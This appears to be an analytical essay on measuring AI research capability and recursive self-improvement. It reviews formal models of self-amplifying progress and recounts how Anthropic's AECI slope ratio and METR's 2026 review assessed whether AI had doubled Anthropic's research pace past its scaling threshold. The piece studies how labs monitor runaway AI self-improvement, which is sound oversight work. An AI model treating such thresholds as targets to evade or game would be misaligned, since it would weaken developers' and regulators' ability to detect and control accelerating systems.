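A battery meant to predict research ability should include decisions whose outcomes the tester already knows. A laboratory could take pairs of experiments that it has run but not published, describe the plans to a model and ask which experiment in each pair worked better. The answers would be scored against results instead of experts' preferences, though the test would cover only ideas that somebody thought worth trying. Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) have built SoundnessBench, a larger test of how well models judge research before it is carried out, from 1,099 real proposals. Its labels come from reviewers' opinions, so it shares some of TASTE's uncertainty. *TasteVal* (2026) compares AI systems with human experts on taste in experiments.

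Other tests should leave the goal vague. METR's evaluation-design task is a good example, especially if graders see a mix of human and AI work without knowing which is which. The battery should also plant errors in experimental results, such as a lucky measurement or leaked test data, and count how many the model finds before it builds on those results. At least a few tasks should cover the whole process from choosing an idea to analysing the results, with a fixed computing budget so that a model cannot make up for poor choices with unlimited attempts.

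These scores would have to be kept separate from the general score. If a model averages 90% on 41 benchmarks and gets 50% on a new test of research judgment, its average falls only to 89%. A minimum score for judgment would reveal the weakness.

Testers would then have to check whether scores on the whole battery predict performance in real research. A laboratory could randomly assign comparable projects to models released within a few months of each other, and have researchers grade the work without knowing which model did it. Detecting a true correlation of 0.5 between scores and grades with reasonable confidence would take about 29 models, more than any one company releases in that time. Several companies would have to pool their results, or testers would have to include models from a longer period and adjust for release date.

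## Formal conditions for improvement that feeds on itself

Even a test battery that predicted research ability perfectly would not show whether AI progress could keep speeding itself up, because that also depends on the strength of the feedback loop. Several researchers have tried to state mathematically when progress would keep accelerating, and breadth is central to some of their formulas but absent from others.

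### The Autonomous AI Scale

Chojecki (2025), in *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI*, makes breadth part of the definition. The Autonomous AI (AAI) Scale rates a system from 0 to 1 on ten axes, and each level above the lowest two has a minimum score for nearly every axis:

| Axis | What it measures | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Actions in a row without human help | 0.6 | 0.75 | 0.9 |
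| Generality | Share of task families passed | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Planning | Depth of the plans it completes | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Memory | How well it keeps and retrieves information | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.85 |
| Tool use | Range of tools it can use, even when they change | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| Self-revision | Gains from changes it makes to itself | above 0 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Coordination | Gains from working as several agents | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
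| Embodiment | Reliable and safe physical action | optional | optional | optional |
| World model | Accuracy of its stated probabilities | 0.6 | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| Economic output | Tasks completed per dollar | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 |

Level 0 is fixed automation, and level 1 is an AI agent that does not revise itself. Chojecki calls level 2 "self-improving AI", level 3 "baby AGI" and level 4 "full AGI". Level 5 is superintelligence, a system that beats teams of human experts in every task family.

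The generality axis is the fraction of domains passed. Self-revision is harder to measure. Suppose an agent builds itself a new search index and its retrieval score rises from 0.78 to 0.84, while a frozen copy's score rises from 0.78 to 0.80. The tester credits the change with the difference, 0.04, then multiplies this by the share of the work that the agent did without people, such as 0.9.

The ten scores combine into one index through a weighted geometric mean:

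index = (x₁^w₁ × x₂^w₂ × … × x₁₀^w₁₀)^(1/10)

Self-revision has a weight of 1.5, embodiment 0.5 and everything else 1. Tripling generality from 0.3 to 0.9 therefore raises the index by only about 12%.

Chojecki's self-improvement coefficient, κ, is the rise in the index divided by the resources the agent spent to achieve it. To reach level 2, a system needs a positive κ in at least one domain for seven days. It must also keep 80% of its index for a week without repairs while websites and software change. Level 3 requires κ to stay above a published minimum in several domains. The system must also find and install a new kind of tool, and the benefit must disappear when testers remove the tool.

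On this scale, a system can count as self-improving with a generality score of just 0.3, which fits the evidence that fairly narrow systems can rewrite their own harnesses. But Chojecki's *The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025), published about two weeks later, reverses the order by making a broadly capable assistant level 2 and defining level 4 by sustained self-improvement. It also redefines κ as the rise in capability per unit of time, so a developer could double κ by doubling the agent's budget. Before adopting the scale, a regulator would have to settle the order of the levels and the definition of κ.

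### Whether one level leads to the next

Chojecki offers a proof that a level 3 system will reach level 5 after spending a finite amount of resources. The proof makes these assumptions, among others:

- κ keeps rising towards its maximum at no less than a set rate.
- Every axis below its threshold keeps rising at some minimum rate.
- The system's margin over human experts keeps growing in each task family until it is large enough.

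The conclusion follows almost immediately from the assumptions, because anything that keeps rising by some minimum amount will eventually pass any fixed threshold. Whether a level 3 system would meet those assumptions is a harder question, and the proof gives no reason to think it would.

The proof requires κ to keep rising however many resources the agent uses. This assumption also conflicts with the index, which cannot exceed 1. A system at 0.6 that gains 0.01 per unit of resources can continue at that rate for at most 40 units, and then κ has to fall.

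The index also has a problem at the bottom of the scale. A zero on any axis makes the whole index zero, and level 1 systems have zero self-revision by definition, so their index is zero however capable they are. If a system scores 0.5 on the other nine axes, raising self-revision from 0 to 0.01 lifts its index from 0 to 0.28, so a trivial change would produce an enormous κ. Chojecki's own illustration, which uses invented numbers and no real agents, is inconsistent with the zero rule because it gives an index of 0.40 to an agent with no self-revision.

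A positive κ shows that a system is improving, but not that each gain makes the next one easier. For that, κ itself has to rise, which Chojecki suggests as an optional test for level 3. The result can depend on the scale. An index that goes from 0.80 to 0.89 to 0.95 is slowing down, since it gains 0.09 and then 0.06. On a log-odds scale, one of those Chojecki proposes for this test, the same system gains 0.70 and then 0.85, so it is speeding up.

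*Psychometric Tests for AI Agents and Their Moduli Space* (Chojecki, 2025) also claims that testing a system on some batteries can bound its shortfall on the others, which would help with measuring breadth. The paper treats all possible batteries as points in a space, with similar batteries close together. Suppose a system's score can change by at most L per unit of distance, and every possible battery lies within a distance δ of one that the tester has used. If the system reaches the threshold on all the tester's batteries, it can fall short on any other by at most 2Lδ. With L at 0.5 and δ at 0.1, the maximum shortfall is 0.1.

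The mathematics is sound, but current models' scores do not change smoothly enough for the guarantee to be useful. Claude Opus 4.6 scored near-perfectly on one ARC-AGI-3 game and zero on another, which suggests that L is very large, so the tester would need an impractical number of batteries.

### The recursive reproduction number

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* leaves breadth out and derives its boundary between fading and self-amplifying gains mathematically. It measures capability, x, by how much cheaper a fixed set of research tasks has become. If the cost of every task halves, x rises by ln 2, or about 0.69. Ignoring delays for now, the pace of progress is

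dx/dt = r × f(x) × e^Φ(x)

Here r is the baseline research effort, f(x) shrinks as the easy ideas run out, and e^Φ(x) is the boost that AI gives to research. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition:

ln(dx/dt) = ln r + ln f(x) + Φ(x)

Now suppose x rises slightly.

1. The first term, ln r, stays the same.
2. The second term falls at a rate σ, which is how quickly research gets harder.
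3. The third term rises at a rate χa. The recursive gain, a, is how much better AI would help research if nothing got in the way. The closure, χ, is the fraction of that help that survives testing, integration, training and deployment.

Progress therefore speeds up as capability rises if χa is greater than σ, or

ℛ = χa / σ > 1

The paper calls ℛ the recursive reproduction number. Epidemiologists use a similar number for how many people each infected person infects.

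For example, if a is 0.8, σ is 0.5 and half of the potential help survives, ℛ is 0.8. If the laboratory improves its testing so that three-quarters survives, ℛ rises to 1.2. The laboratory has then crossed the threshold without making its model any broader or more capable.

The full model includes a delay, τ, before an improvement starts to help with research. Let ξ be a small lead over the path that progress would otherwise have taken, and let v be the current pace. Then

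dξ/dt = −vσ ξ(t) + vχa ξ(t − τ)

A lead can stay constant only if the two terms cancel, which happens when χa equals σ, whatever the pace or the delay. If a laboratory gets slightly ahead through a lucky discovery, its lead fades when ℛ is below 1 and grows when ℛ is above 1, so the transition at ℛ = 1 is a stability boundary.

The values of χ, a and σ can all change with capability, but no particular level of capability marks the boundary. The paper's scenarios illustrate this. They define AGI as halfway from today's capability to the limit of current methods, and superintelligence as four-fifths of the way. The values of ℛ below follow from the paper's formulas:

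| Recursive gain (a) | ℛ today | ℛ at AGI | Years to AGI | Years from AGI to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 24 | 72 |
| 0.5 | 0.13 | 0.12 | 21.4 | 52.8 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 12.9 | 11.8 |
| 6 | 1.50 | 1.49 | 8.4 | 2.7 |
| 15 | 3.75 | 3.72 | 4.5 | 0.5 |

At the same level of capability, ℛ ranges from 0 to almost 4. In the scenario with a gain of 3, it starts below 1, peaks at about 1.06 and falls back below 1 before AGI, because closure improves first and then research gets harder. A threshold set at AGI would miss the whole period in which the feedback amplified itself. The dates are only illustrative, because the paper took the 24-year baseline from expert surveys and chose the other values to show different patterns.

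A laboratory might cross the boundary without a dramatic change in its progress. If each improvement takes half a year to feed back into research and ℛ is 1.2, a lead takes at least 1.9 years to double, however many researchers and computers the laboratory adds. Fast progress is also poor evidence that a laboratory has crossed the boundary, because a large budget can produce it while ℛ is low. METR's finding that the pace of Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled therefore doesn't show which side of the boundary the company is on.

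Two companies can also cross the boundary together when neither would cross it alone. Suppose each has an ℛ of 0.7 from its own improvements and gets another 0.4 from the other's published work and tools. Together they have an ℛ of 1.1. A regulator who tested each company separately would miss this.

The main objection is that nobody has measured the model's most important parameters. The paper acknowledges that it has no direct estimates of the recursive gain, how closure rises with capability, or how quickly research gets harder. The result that budgets don't affect the boundary also depends on the equation's simple form, in which r multiplies everything else. More computing power could let a laboratory test more of its AI's ideas, which would raise χ and therefore ℛ.

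### The elasticity condition

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) reach a similar condition using quantities that companies could more easily measure. They ask when AI progress would accelerate even if the number of researchers and computers stayed the same, and they call this self-sustaining acceleration.

Their model uses elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. If 1% more staff produces 0.5% more research, the elasticity is 0.5. Let A be algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when developers can train an equally capable model with half the computing power. Four elasticities describe the loop:

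- **φ** is how much a 1% rise in A changes the rate of new improvements, with research effort unchanged. It is low when ideas get harder to find.
- **λ** is how much 1% more research effort raises that rate.
- **ρ** is how much a 1% rise in AI capability increases research effort, counting people, AI researchers and computing power for experiments.
- **c** is how much a 1% rise in A increases capability.

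If A rises by 1%, capability rises by c percent, research effort by ρc percent and the rate of new improvements by λρc percent. Adding the direct effect gives a total of φ + λρc percent. For A to grow at an increasing percentage rate, the rate of improvements has to rise by more than A did:

φ + λρc > 1

If φ is below 1, subtracting it from both sides and dividing by 1 − φ gives

[λ / (1 − φ)] × ρ × c > 1

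The part in brackets is the return to research. On a steady path, it equals the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort, so an analyst can estimate it without knowing λ or φ separately.

### The 15% requirement

Cunningham and colleagues quantify the condition using the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). They define capability as e^ECI, so each additional ECI point raises capability by the same percentage.

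1. Algorithmic efficiency has roughly tripled each year, and so have staff and computing power. The return to research is ln 3 / ln 3, or 1.
2. ECI scores rise with the logarithm of training compute, with a slope of about 6.5. If better algorithms work just like more compute, c is also 6.5, and doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points.
3. The condition becomes 1 × ρ × 6.5 > 1, so ρ has to be above 0.15.

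Each ECI point must therefore raise research productivity by about 15%. To estimate the actual figure, Cunningham and colleagues compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. They assume that AI gave engineers no benefit at the start and, based on Anthropic's survey of its own staff, a fourfold uplift at the end. That gives ln 4 / 16, or about 9% per point.

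By this estimate, the loop has 0.56 of the strength it needs. To reach 1, the 16 points would have had to raise productivity almost twelvefold. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. They also point out that making engineers four times as productive does not quadruple total research effort, because research also needs computing power.

### How easily the verdict changes

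The verdict depends on several uncertain inputs. Published estimates of algorithmic progress range from 1.5 times a year, for small models in the first stage of training, to 10 times a year for all stages. Estimates of staff growth range from two to three times a year. Technical workers in a METR survey reported an uplift of only 1.4 to 2 times. Changing these inputs gives:

| Change from the original estimate | Needed per ECI point | Estimated per ECI point | Strength of the loop |
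|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | 9% | 0.56 |
| Uplift of 2 times | 15% | 4% | 0.28 |
| Uplift of 1.4 times | 15% | 2% | 0.14 |
| Algorithms improve 1.5 times a year | 42% | 9% | 0.21 |
| Algorithms improve 10 times a year | 7% | 9% | 1.18 |
| Research effort grows 2 times a year | 10% | 9% | 0.89 |
| Algorithms improve 10 times a year, uplift of 2 times | 7% | 4% | 0.59 |

The strength of the loop varies more than eightfold, and a plausible change to one input is enough to reverse the conclusion. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites central estimates of the return to research between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. With the other inputs unchanged, the loop's strength would be 0.68 at the bottom of that range and 1.07 at the top.

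The 9% is also an average over a year and a half, while the condition is about the latest models. If the first 10 of the 16 points brought uplift to 1.4 times and the last 6 brought it to 4 times, each of the last 6 points added about 17%, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the benefit per point is probably rising, so they don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

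METR found some contrary evidence when it measured how much agents could speed up the training of a small language model. The agents found the first improvements cheaply, but their progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run. Each 1% of speed-up from human contributors cost about $2,500 in labour, and their returns fell much more slowly. If agents mostly find the easy improvements, paying for more of their time will do little to strengthen the self-improvement loop.

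The calibration also treats better algorithms and more compute as interchangeable. If some new algorithms help only very large models, a laboratory with fixed compute could not take full advantage of them, and the calibrated c would be too high. The calibration relies on the ECI, which has weaknesses as an interval scale and as a guide to research ability.

### Where breadth enters the condition

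The elasticity condition does not include breadth itself. Cunningham and colleagues divide capability into a narrow kind, which improves algorithms, and a broad kind, which is useful in the rest of the economy. Only the narrow kind feeds back into research, so AI might accelerate its own development while a general breadth score hardly changed.

Breadth within AI research matters because of bottlenecks. In Cunningham and colleagues' model, AI that can improve only one part of the training process may cause just a short spurt of progress, which ends when the other parts account for most of the cost. For the spurt to continue, AI has to start improving those parts too.

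Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, puts this kind of breadth into the formula, as the share of research tasks that AI can do. Let α be that share. With unlimited computing power, AI could multiply research output by at most

(1 − α)^(−1 / (1 − s))

where s is how easily plentiful work on some tasks can make up for scarce work on others. With Tadepalli's estimate of 0.61 for s, a system that does half the tasks could raise output up to 6 times, and one that does nine-tenths could raise it about 370 times. These limits are far above the 2 and 10 times in the earlier bottleneck calculation, which assumed that extra work on one stage could not make up for a shortage at another.

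In practice, however, computing power is limited, and a broader system has to spread it over more tasks. Tadepalli therefore finds that a self-sustaining acceleration needs two kinds of progress, and that fast progress on one cannot make up for slow progress on the other. Each time total research effort doubles, the limit set by α must more than double, and so must the amount of research AI can do with the same computers.

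Tadepalli estimates the first return at 3.45 and the second at 1.07. Both must exceed 1 for the acceleration to occur. The 95% ranges are wide, at 0.60 to 8.22 for the first and 0.45 to 2.52 for the second, and the acceleration occurs in 49% of simulations. The second return, efficiency, is the weaker of the two in 80% of simulations. By this estimate, breadth across research tasks is growing fast enough, and the outcome depends mostly on whether AI researchers get cheaper to run.

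That estimate relies on METR's time horizons to measure how quickly AI takes over research tasks, so it may be too optimistic if models do worse on real research than on METR's tests. The model also covers only the computing power that runs AI researchers, so a shortage of computing power for experiments or training could prevent the acceleration even if both conditions held.

### Equal breadth on opposite sides of the line

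Three laboratories using the same model can get different results from the elasticity condition. Cunningham and colleagues put the value of one more ECI point at about 15% to 30% more AI researchers. In their model, multiplying this by the share of research spending that goes on running AI researchers gives ρ. The example uses 30%, the top of the range:

| | Laboratory A | Laboratory B | Laboratory C |
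|---|---|---|---|
| Domains the model passes | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Share of research spending on running AI researchers | 60% | 20% | 60% |
| Research effort gained per ECI point | 18% | 6% | 18% |
| Return to research | 1 | 1 | 0.7 |
| **Strength of the loop** | **1.17** | **0.39** | **0.82** |

Only Laboratory A is above the threshold. Laboratory B spends too little on computing power for its AI researchers, and Laboratory C works in a field where ideas become harder to find more quickly. All three would have the same breadth score.

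This method also gives a second check on the 9% estimate. If the return to research is 1, a laboratory would have to spend more than half its research budget running AI researchers to cross the threshold, even at the top of the range. Cunningham and colleagues have no data on that share but believe it is still low. It may be rising quickly, since OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months.

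### The data that would settle the parameters

Laboratories already hold much of the missing information. To estimate the return to research, analysts need the training compute of models released since 2024 and a breakdown of research spending into people, experiments and running AI. To estimate ρ, a laboratory could randomly give some teams a newer model and others an older one, then compare how much research they complete. Dividing the difference by the gap between the models in ECI points would give an estimate to use in place of the staff survey behind the 9%.

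Measuring the reproduction number requires a longer study. A laboratory would have to record which AI-generated improvements reach the next model, how long they take to get there and how much they speed up the research that follows. Repeating these measurements over several generations of models would show whether the difficulty of research was growing faster than AI's usefulness.

Chan and colleagues recommend that governments consider requiring companies to report such figures in a standard form to officials and outside auditors. For questions that need expensive experiments, Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a laboratory could start more cheaply by asking its research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. If doubling the researchers alone would help very little, computing power is the bottleneck, and adding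 AI researchers would not help much either.

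## A capability index in use: Anthropic's acceleration test

Anthropic already combines internal data of this kind with a capability index. Since April 2026, it has used its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index to help judge whether AI is speeding up its research enough to cross a written threshold. METR later spent eleven weeks checking this. The index gives one general score rather than counting domains, so it did not test breadth directly. But the case shows what happens when a company ties a threshold to a number estimated from many benchmarks.

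### The threshold

Under its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic reaches the threshold for automated research if a model could replace all its research staff at a competitive cost, or if AI dramatically speeds up progress, for example by doubling the pace. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, explains that the version in force since July defines the doubling more precisely, as two years' worth of ordinary progress in one year. Anthropic compares its pace both with what it would expect without significant help from AI and with the fastest progress it has sustained without such help. It must also be plausible that automation accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, and likely that the trend would lead to even greater acceleration if it continued. Anthropic can reach the threshold if it "observes or expects" all this, so a forecast can be enough.

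In its April system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic wrote that it wants the threshold to trigger early in a feedback loop, before AI development becomes extremely fast.

### From benchmark scores to a slope ratio

Anthropic's index, the AECI, uses the same statistical method as Epoch AI's index, the ECI. It covers about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly Anthropic's own. Only a few models and benchmarks connect the two sets of data, so AECI scores are not comparable with public ECI scores.

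To measure acceleration, Anthropic follows these steps:

1. Take the best score for each of its models, across all reasoning settings.
2. Drop any model that did not beat every earlier one.
3. Choose one of the remaining models as a breakpoint.
4. Fit one straight line to the scores before the breakpoint and another to the scores after it.
5. Divide the later slope by the earlier one.

The result, called the slope ratio, is Anthropic's measure of acceleration.

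Suppose a laboratory has released six models:

| Model | Month of release | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 130 |
| B | 6 | 135 |
| C | 12 | 140 |
| D | 15 | 143 |
| E | 18 | 146 |
| F | 21 | 154 |

To keep the arithmetic short, each line here runs straight from the first model in its period to the last. With the breakpoint at Model C, the laboratory gained 10 points in the first 12 months and 14 points in the next 9:

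slope ratio = (14 / 9) / (10 / 12) = 1.9

Anthropic repeats the calculation with each of the three models before the newest one as the breakpoint. In the example, the choice makes a large difference:

| Breakpoint | Earlier pace (points a year) | Later pace (points a year) | Slope ratio | Ratio if F's true score is 151 | Ratio if F's true score is 157 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model C | 10.0 | 18.7 | 1.9 | 1.5 | 2.3 |
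| Model D | 10.4 | 22.0 | 2.1 | 1.5 | 2.7 |
| Model E | 10.7 | 32.0 | 3.0 | 1.9 | 4.1 |

The latest breakpoint gives the highest ratio because the later period then consists only of Model F's jump. That ratio is also the least reliable, since a three-point error in a single score can put it anywhere from 1.9 to 4.1.

Anthropic uses the slope ratio to rule out acceleration caused by AI. If the line has not become steeper, the company reasons, there is no acceleration to attribute to AI. A steeper line does not show that AI is responsible, because more staff, better tools or more computing power can also speed up a laboratory.

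That reasoning may not hold if ideas are getting harder to find. Suppose the laboratory's pace would have fallen from 10 points a year to 5 without AI, but AI doubles it back to 10. The line stays straight and the ratio is 1, even though half of the progress now depends on AI. The laboratory would still be below Anthropic's threshold because it is moving no faster than before, but a feedback loop could already have begun.

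### The Claude Mythos Preview result

Anthropic first published a slope ratio in the April system card. The ratio was between 1.86 and 4.3, depending on the breakpoint, and the test did not rule out acceleration.

Anthropic checked whether its method had produced the bend by removing groups of benchmarks and models. It also recalculated the index as it would have stood at each earlier release, to see whether every new model looks like a break in the trend at first. The bend remained, but its size varied a lot. Most of the benchmarks were too easy for Mythos Preview, so its score had wide error bars. Anthropic was most uncertain about its choice of benchmarks, since another reasonable choice could have made the model look stronger or weaker.

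Anthropic nevertheless concluded that it had not crossed the threshold. Its main reason was its Responsible Scaling Officer's judgment that the model was not close to replacing researchers, especially senior ones. The officer based this on conversations with employees and on watching how research was going. Anthropic also gave four reasons why the bend did not reflect a doubling caused by AI.

The most direct explanation was that people had made the advances behind the jump. Anthropic interviewed the researchers involved, who confirmed that they had worked without significant help from the weaker AI models available at the time. Outsiders cannot check this because the company gave further details only to external reviewers. Interviews about major advances may also miss small time savings spread over hundreds of experiments. But the explanation can be tested against later models. If a single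 human advance caused the jump, progress should return to its old pace afterwards and the slope ratio should fall. In the example, if the models after F gain 10 points a year, the ratio at Model E drops from 3.0 to about 1.5 within nine months.

Anthropic also argued that the ratio is backward-looking, because the slope up to Mythos Preview reflects the work of the people and models that built it, and the model's own effect will appear only in its successors. This is correct, but it doesn't show that the company was below the threshold. If earlier, weaker models had already doubled the pace, a stronger one would hardly have slowed it down. The argument is instead a reason to doubt that any test of past slopes can give early warning.

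A further reason concerned productivity. Technical staff estimated how much more productive Mythos Preview made them than they would be with no AI at all, and the geometric mean was about 4 times. Anthropic replied that research also needs computing power to test ideas at scale, so output per person and progress do not rise together. It estimated that doubling the pace through productivity alone would take roughly ten times the uplift it saw, or about 40 times. If progress rises with a fixed power e of uplift, that estimate implies

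40^e = 2, so e = ln 2 / ln 40 ≈ 0.19

A fourfold uplift would then speed up progress by a factor of 4^0.19, or about 1.3. With an exponent of 0.5, the same uplift would double the pace. The conclusion therefore depends on the exponent, which nobody has measured well.

The fourfold figure is doubtful too. Replies varied widely, and a geometric mean of 4 could come from one person who answers 16 and another who answers 1. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, the AI safety group Redwood Research asks what the survey question was and how long people spent on it. The group suggests leaving such surveys out of system cards if Anthropic doesn't find them meaningful.

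METR researcher Kwa (2026) tried to estimate uplift from behaviour instead. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors merged 8 times as much code a day as in 2021 to 2024. Every economic model Kwa tried implied that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' output. The calculation assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it was before 2025, which may overstate AI's effect. Others at METR disagree with the conclusion.

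Finally, Anthropic reported following up on several major research contributions that staff had credited to Mythos Preview in its first weeks of use. Each was real but smaller or different than it had seemed, and in some cases the model had reliably carried out a person's plan. Anthropic acknowledges that it only followed up claims of success, so it could have missed contributions that nobody had noticed. AI could also speed up research through many small gains without making any major discovery.

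External testers found that the model could come up with research insights on its own when the goal was clear. On an unpublished machine-learning task, it rediscovered four of five key insights, while Claude Opus 4.6 found two. The testers estimated that finding and testing those insights would take an experienced engineer several days to a week. But the task gave fast, clear feedback, and the model still overrated its ideas and tested its hypotheses too little.

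The argument for crediting humans is the strongest of the four. The other three mostly show how hard it is to infer a cause from a slope.

### The figure from May to October

In May, METR (2026) published a review of Anthropic's February risk report, which covered models up to Claude Opus 4.6. METR agreed that the risk from automated research was very low, but it did not think Anthropic's evidence established this. The staff survey was small, its questions were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility of a large acceleration before full automation, which a slope ratio can help detect.

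The June card for Claude Mythos 5 provided weak evidence for a one-off jump. Anthropic described the model's capabilities as "on the expected trendline of improvement" and wrote that external testing by METR was consistent with its conclusions. The evidence was weak because a model can be on trend even when the trend has become steeper. Anthropic's staff had also had access to Mythos Preview for only 15 weeks, since February 24, so that model had little time to influence its successor.

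Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported that by August, Anthropic believed AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a guide to the company's report for security specialists, notes that Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as "low", but with noticeably less conviction than before.

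Anthropic believed that its AI models had become a key reason the faster trend continued, although they had not caused the original speed-up in 2025. This is an important change from April. An acceleration can begin with a human discovery and then continue because of AI, so showing that people caused the first jump does not establish what is driving progress a year later.

Mowshowitz (2026) reports the next figures in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Anthropic put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more in its September card for Claude Opus 5.5, and at about 1.7 times in its card for a Haiku model.

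### METR's assessment

METR published the results of its own investigation on November 5. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that Anthropic invited METR to investigate while preparing to sell shares to the public. METR is funded by donations and took no payment, although Anthropic let it use its models for free.

METR's investigation ran from August 12 to October 29 and occupied the equivalent of roughly two and a half full-time employees, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR staff held about fifteen interviews and studied data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. They did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or its unreleased models, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026).

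METR estimated that AECI scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025. The other figures show how uncertain this is:

| Estimate | Acceleration |
|---|---|
| AECI, central estimate | 1.9 |
| AECI, 95% interval | 1.5 to 2.8 |
| AECI, across alternative methods | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| With models from all developers | 1.4 |
| Range that would not surprise METR, on all the evidence | about 1.3 to 3 |

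METR offers two explanations for the drop to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may be too low, which would exaggerate its acceleration. Alternatively, other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks than Anthropic does.

Including unreleased models raises the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to about 1.9, so an outsider working only from released models would have underestimated it. Mowshowitz points out that with public models alone, one could argue that progress jumped once, at Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace. The internal models' scores, however, keep rising steeply after that jump.

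The additional models are weaker evidence than their number suggests. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph and noticed that two internal models share dates with public ones. The internal models are probably versions of the same underlying models as the public ones, and they score only 1.6 to 1.7 points higher, about three weeks of progress at the recent pace of 29 points a year. dprkay finds that a jump at Mythos combined with a slope 1.63 times the old one fits the data quite well. On that reading, AI may have contributed to a real acceleration, though noticeably less than a doubling.

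### How much of the acceleration came from AI

METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%. It is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the change, and it thinks other factors played a larger part in late 2025.

By METR's central figures, Anthropic's pace has risen from 1 to 1.9, and AI accounts for 80% of that 0.9 increase, or 0.72. Without AI's contribution, the pace would have been 1.18. Anthropic is therefore moving almost twice as fast as it used to, but only about 1.6 times (1.9 / 1.18) as fast as it would without AI. The policy mentions both comparisons, so how close the company is to its threshold depends on which one matters more.

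These figures also conflict with Anthropic's reasoning in April. With an exponent of 0.19, AI would have to make researchers more than 12 times as productive to multiply the pace by 1.6. Perhaps uplift rose that much in half a year, but it seems more likely that the exponent was too low or that AI also helps in ways other than saving researchers' time, such as making better use of computing power.

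Anthropic's acceleration may also have an explanation that involves no help from AI. After METR's report, nostalgebraist proposed one in a comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running thread on the forum LessWrong. The leading scores on the public index began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, when reasoning models arrived. But nostalgebraist finds that this acceleration came from OpenAI's models and that Anthropic's showed no such change until late 2025. Each company's rate of improvement roughly doubled, once. Nobody credited coding agents with OpenAI's speed-up, because the agents of 2024 were not good enough. Anthropic may have started to benefit from the same large-scale reasoning training a year later.

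This fits both METR's lower figure of 1.4 for all developers and the view, shared by METR and Anthropic, that something other than AI started the change in 2025. The disagreement is about what has sustained it. If a new training method is responsible, scores should keep rising along a straight line until the method is exhausted, but if AI is speeding up AI research, the line should keep getting steeper. One year of scores from one company is too little data to distinguish between these explanations.

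METR may have better evidence than it could publish. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and METR says it redacted a majority of the evidence it found most informative. Anthropic said it removed these details because they "could accelerate other AI developers." METR could still publish its main conclusions and list what it had to leave out. It also warns that much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations, so the full report might not settle the matter.

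### The August report reconsidered

On the same day, METR published a second document, its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of July 15 were low, but considered it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold by then.

METR had read both the public version of the August report and a private one. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two. In the public version, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2." In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private figures.

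At 1.97, a company makes 23.6 months of ordinary progress in a year, and at 2 it makes 24. No measurement in this field is accurate enough to detect that difference. "Less than 2" was a fair description of the central estimate, but readers could not tell from it how close the company was to its own threshold. Even so, Zinner reports that most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic lean towards thinking the company had not crossed the threshold in July.

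Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted report, concluded on November 6 that Anthropic had now crossed the threshold.

### Crossing the threshold by expectation

Anthropic reached the same verdict four days later in its prospectus, the document describing risks to investors that a company must file before it sells shares to the American public. Zinner compares three versions. On October 26, the company warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On November 2, it added that this had already happened and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On November 10, it announced that it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. It specified that it had not based the decision on what it had observed from current models.

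One day earlier, in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had written that the model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain." That is compatible with the later statement, which is about where the company's research is heading rather than about a single model.

A forecast can give earlier warning than benchmark scores, but it is harder to check. Outsiders cannot reproduce the decision because Anthropic has not said which models it has in mind, how much acceleration it expects from them or when it expects it, and METR lists forecasts for future models among the material it could not publish.

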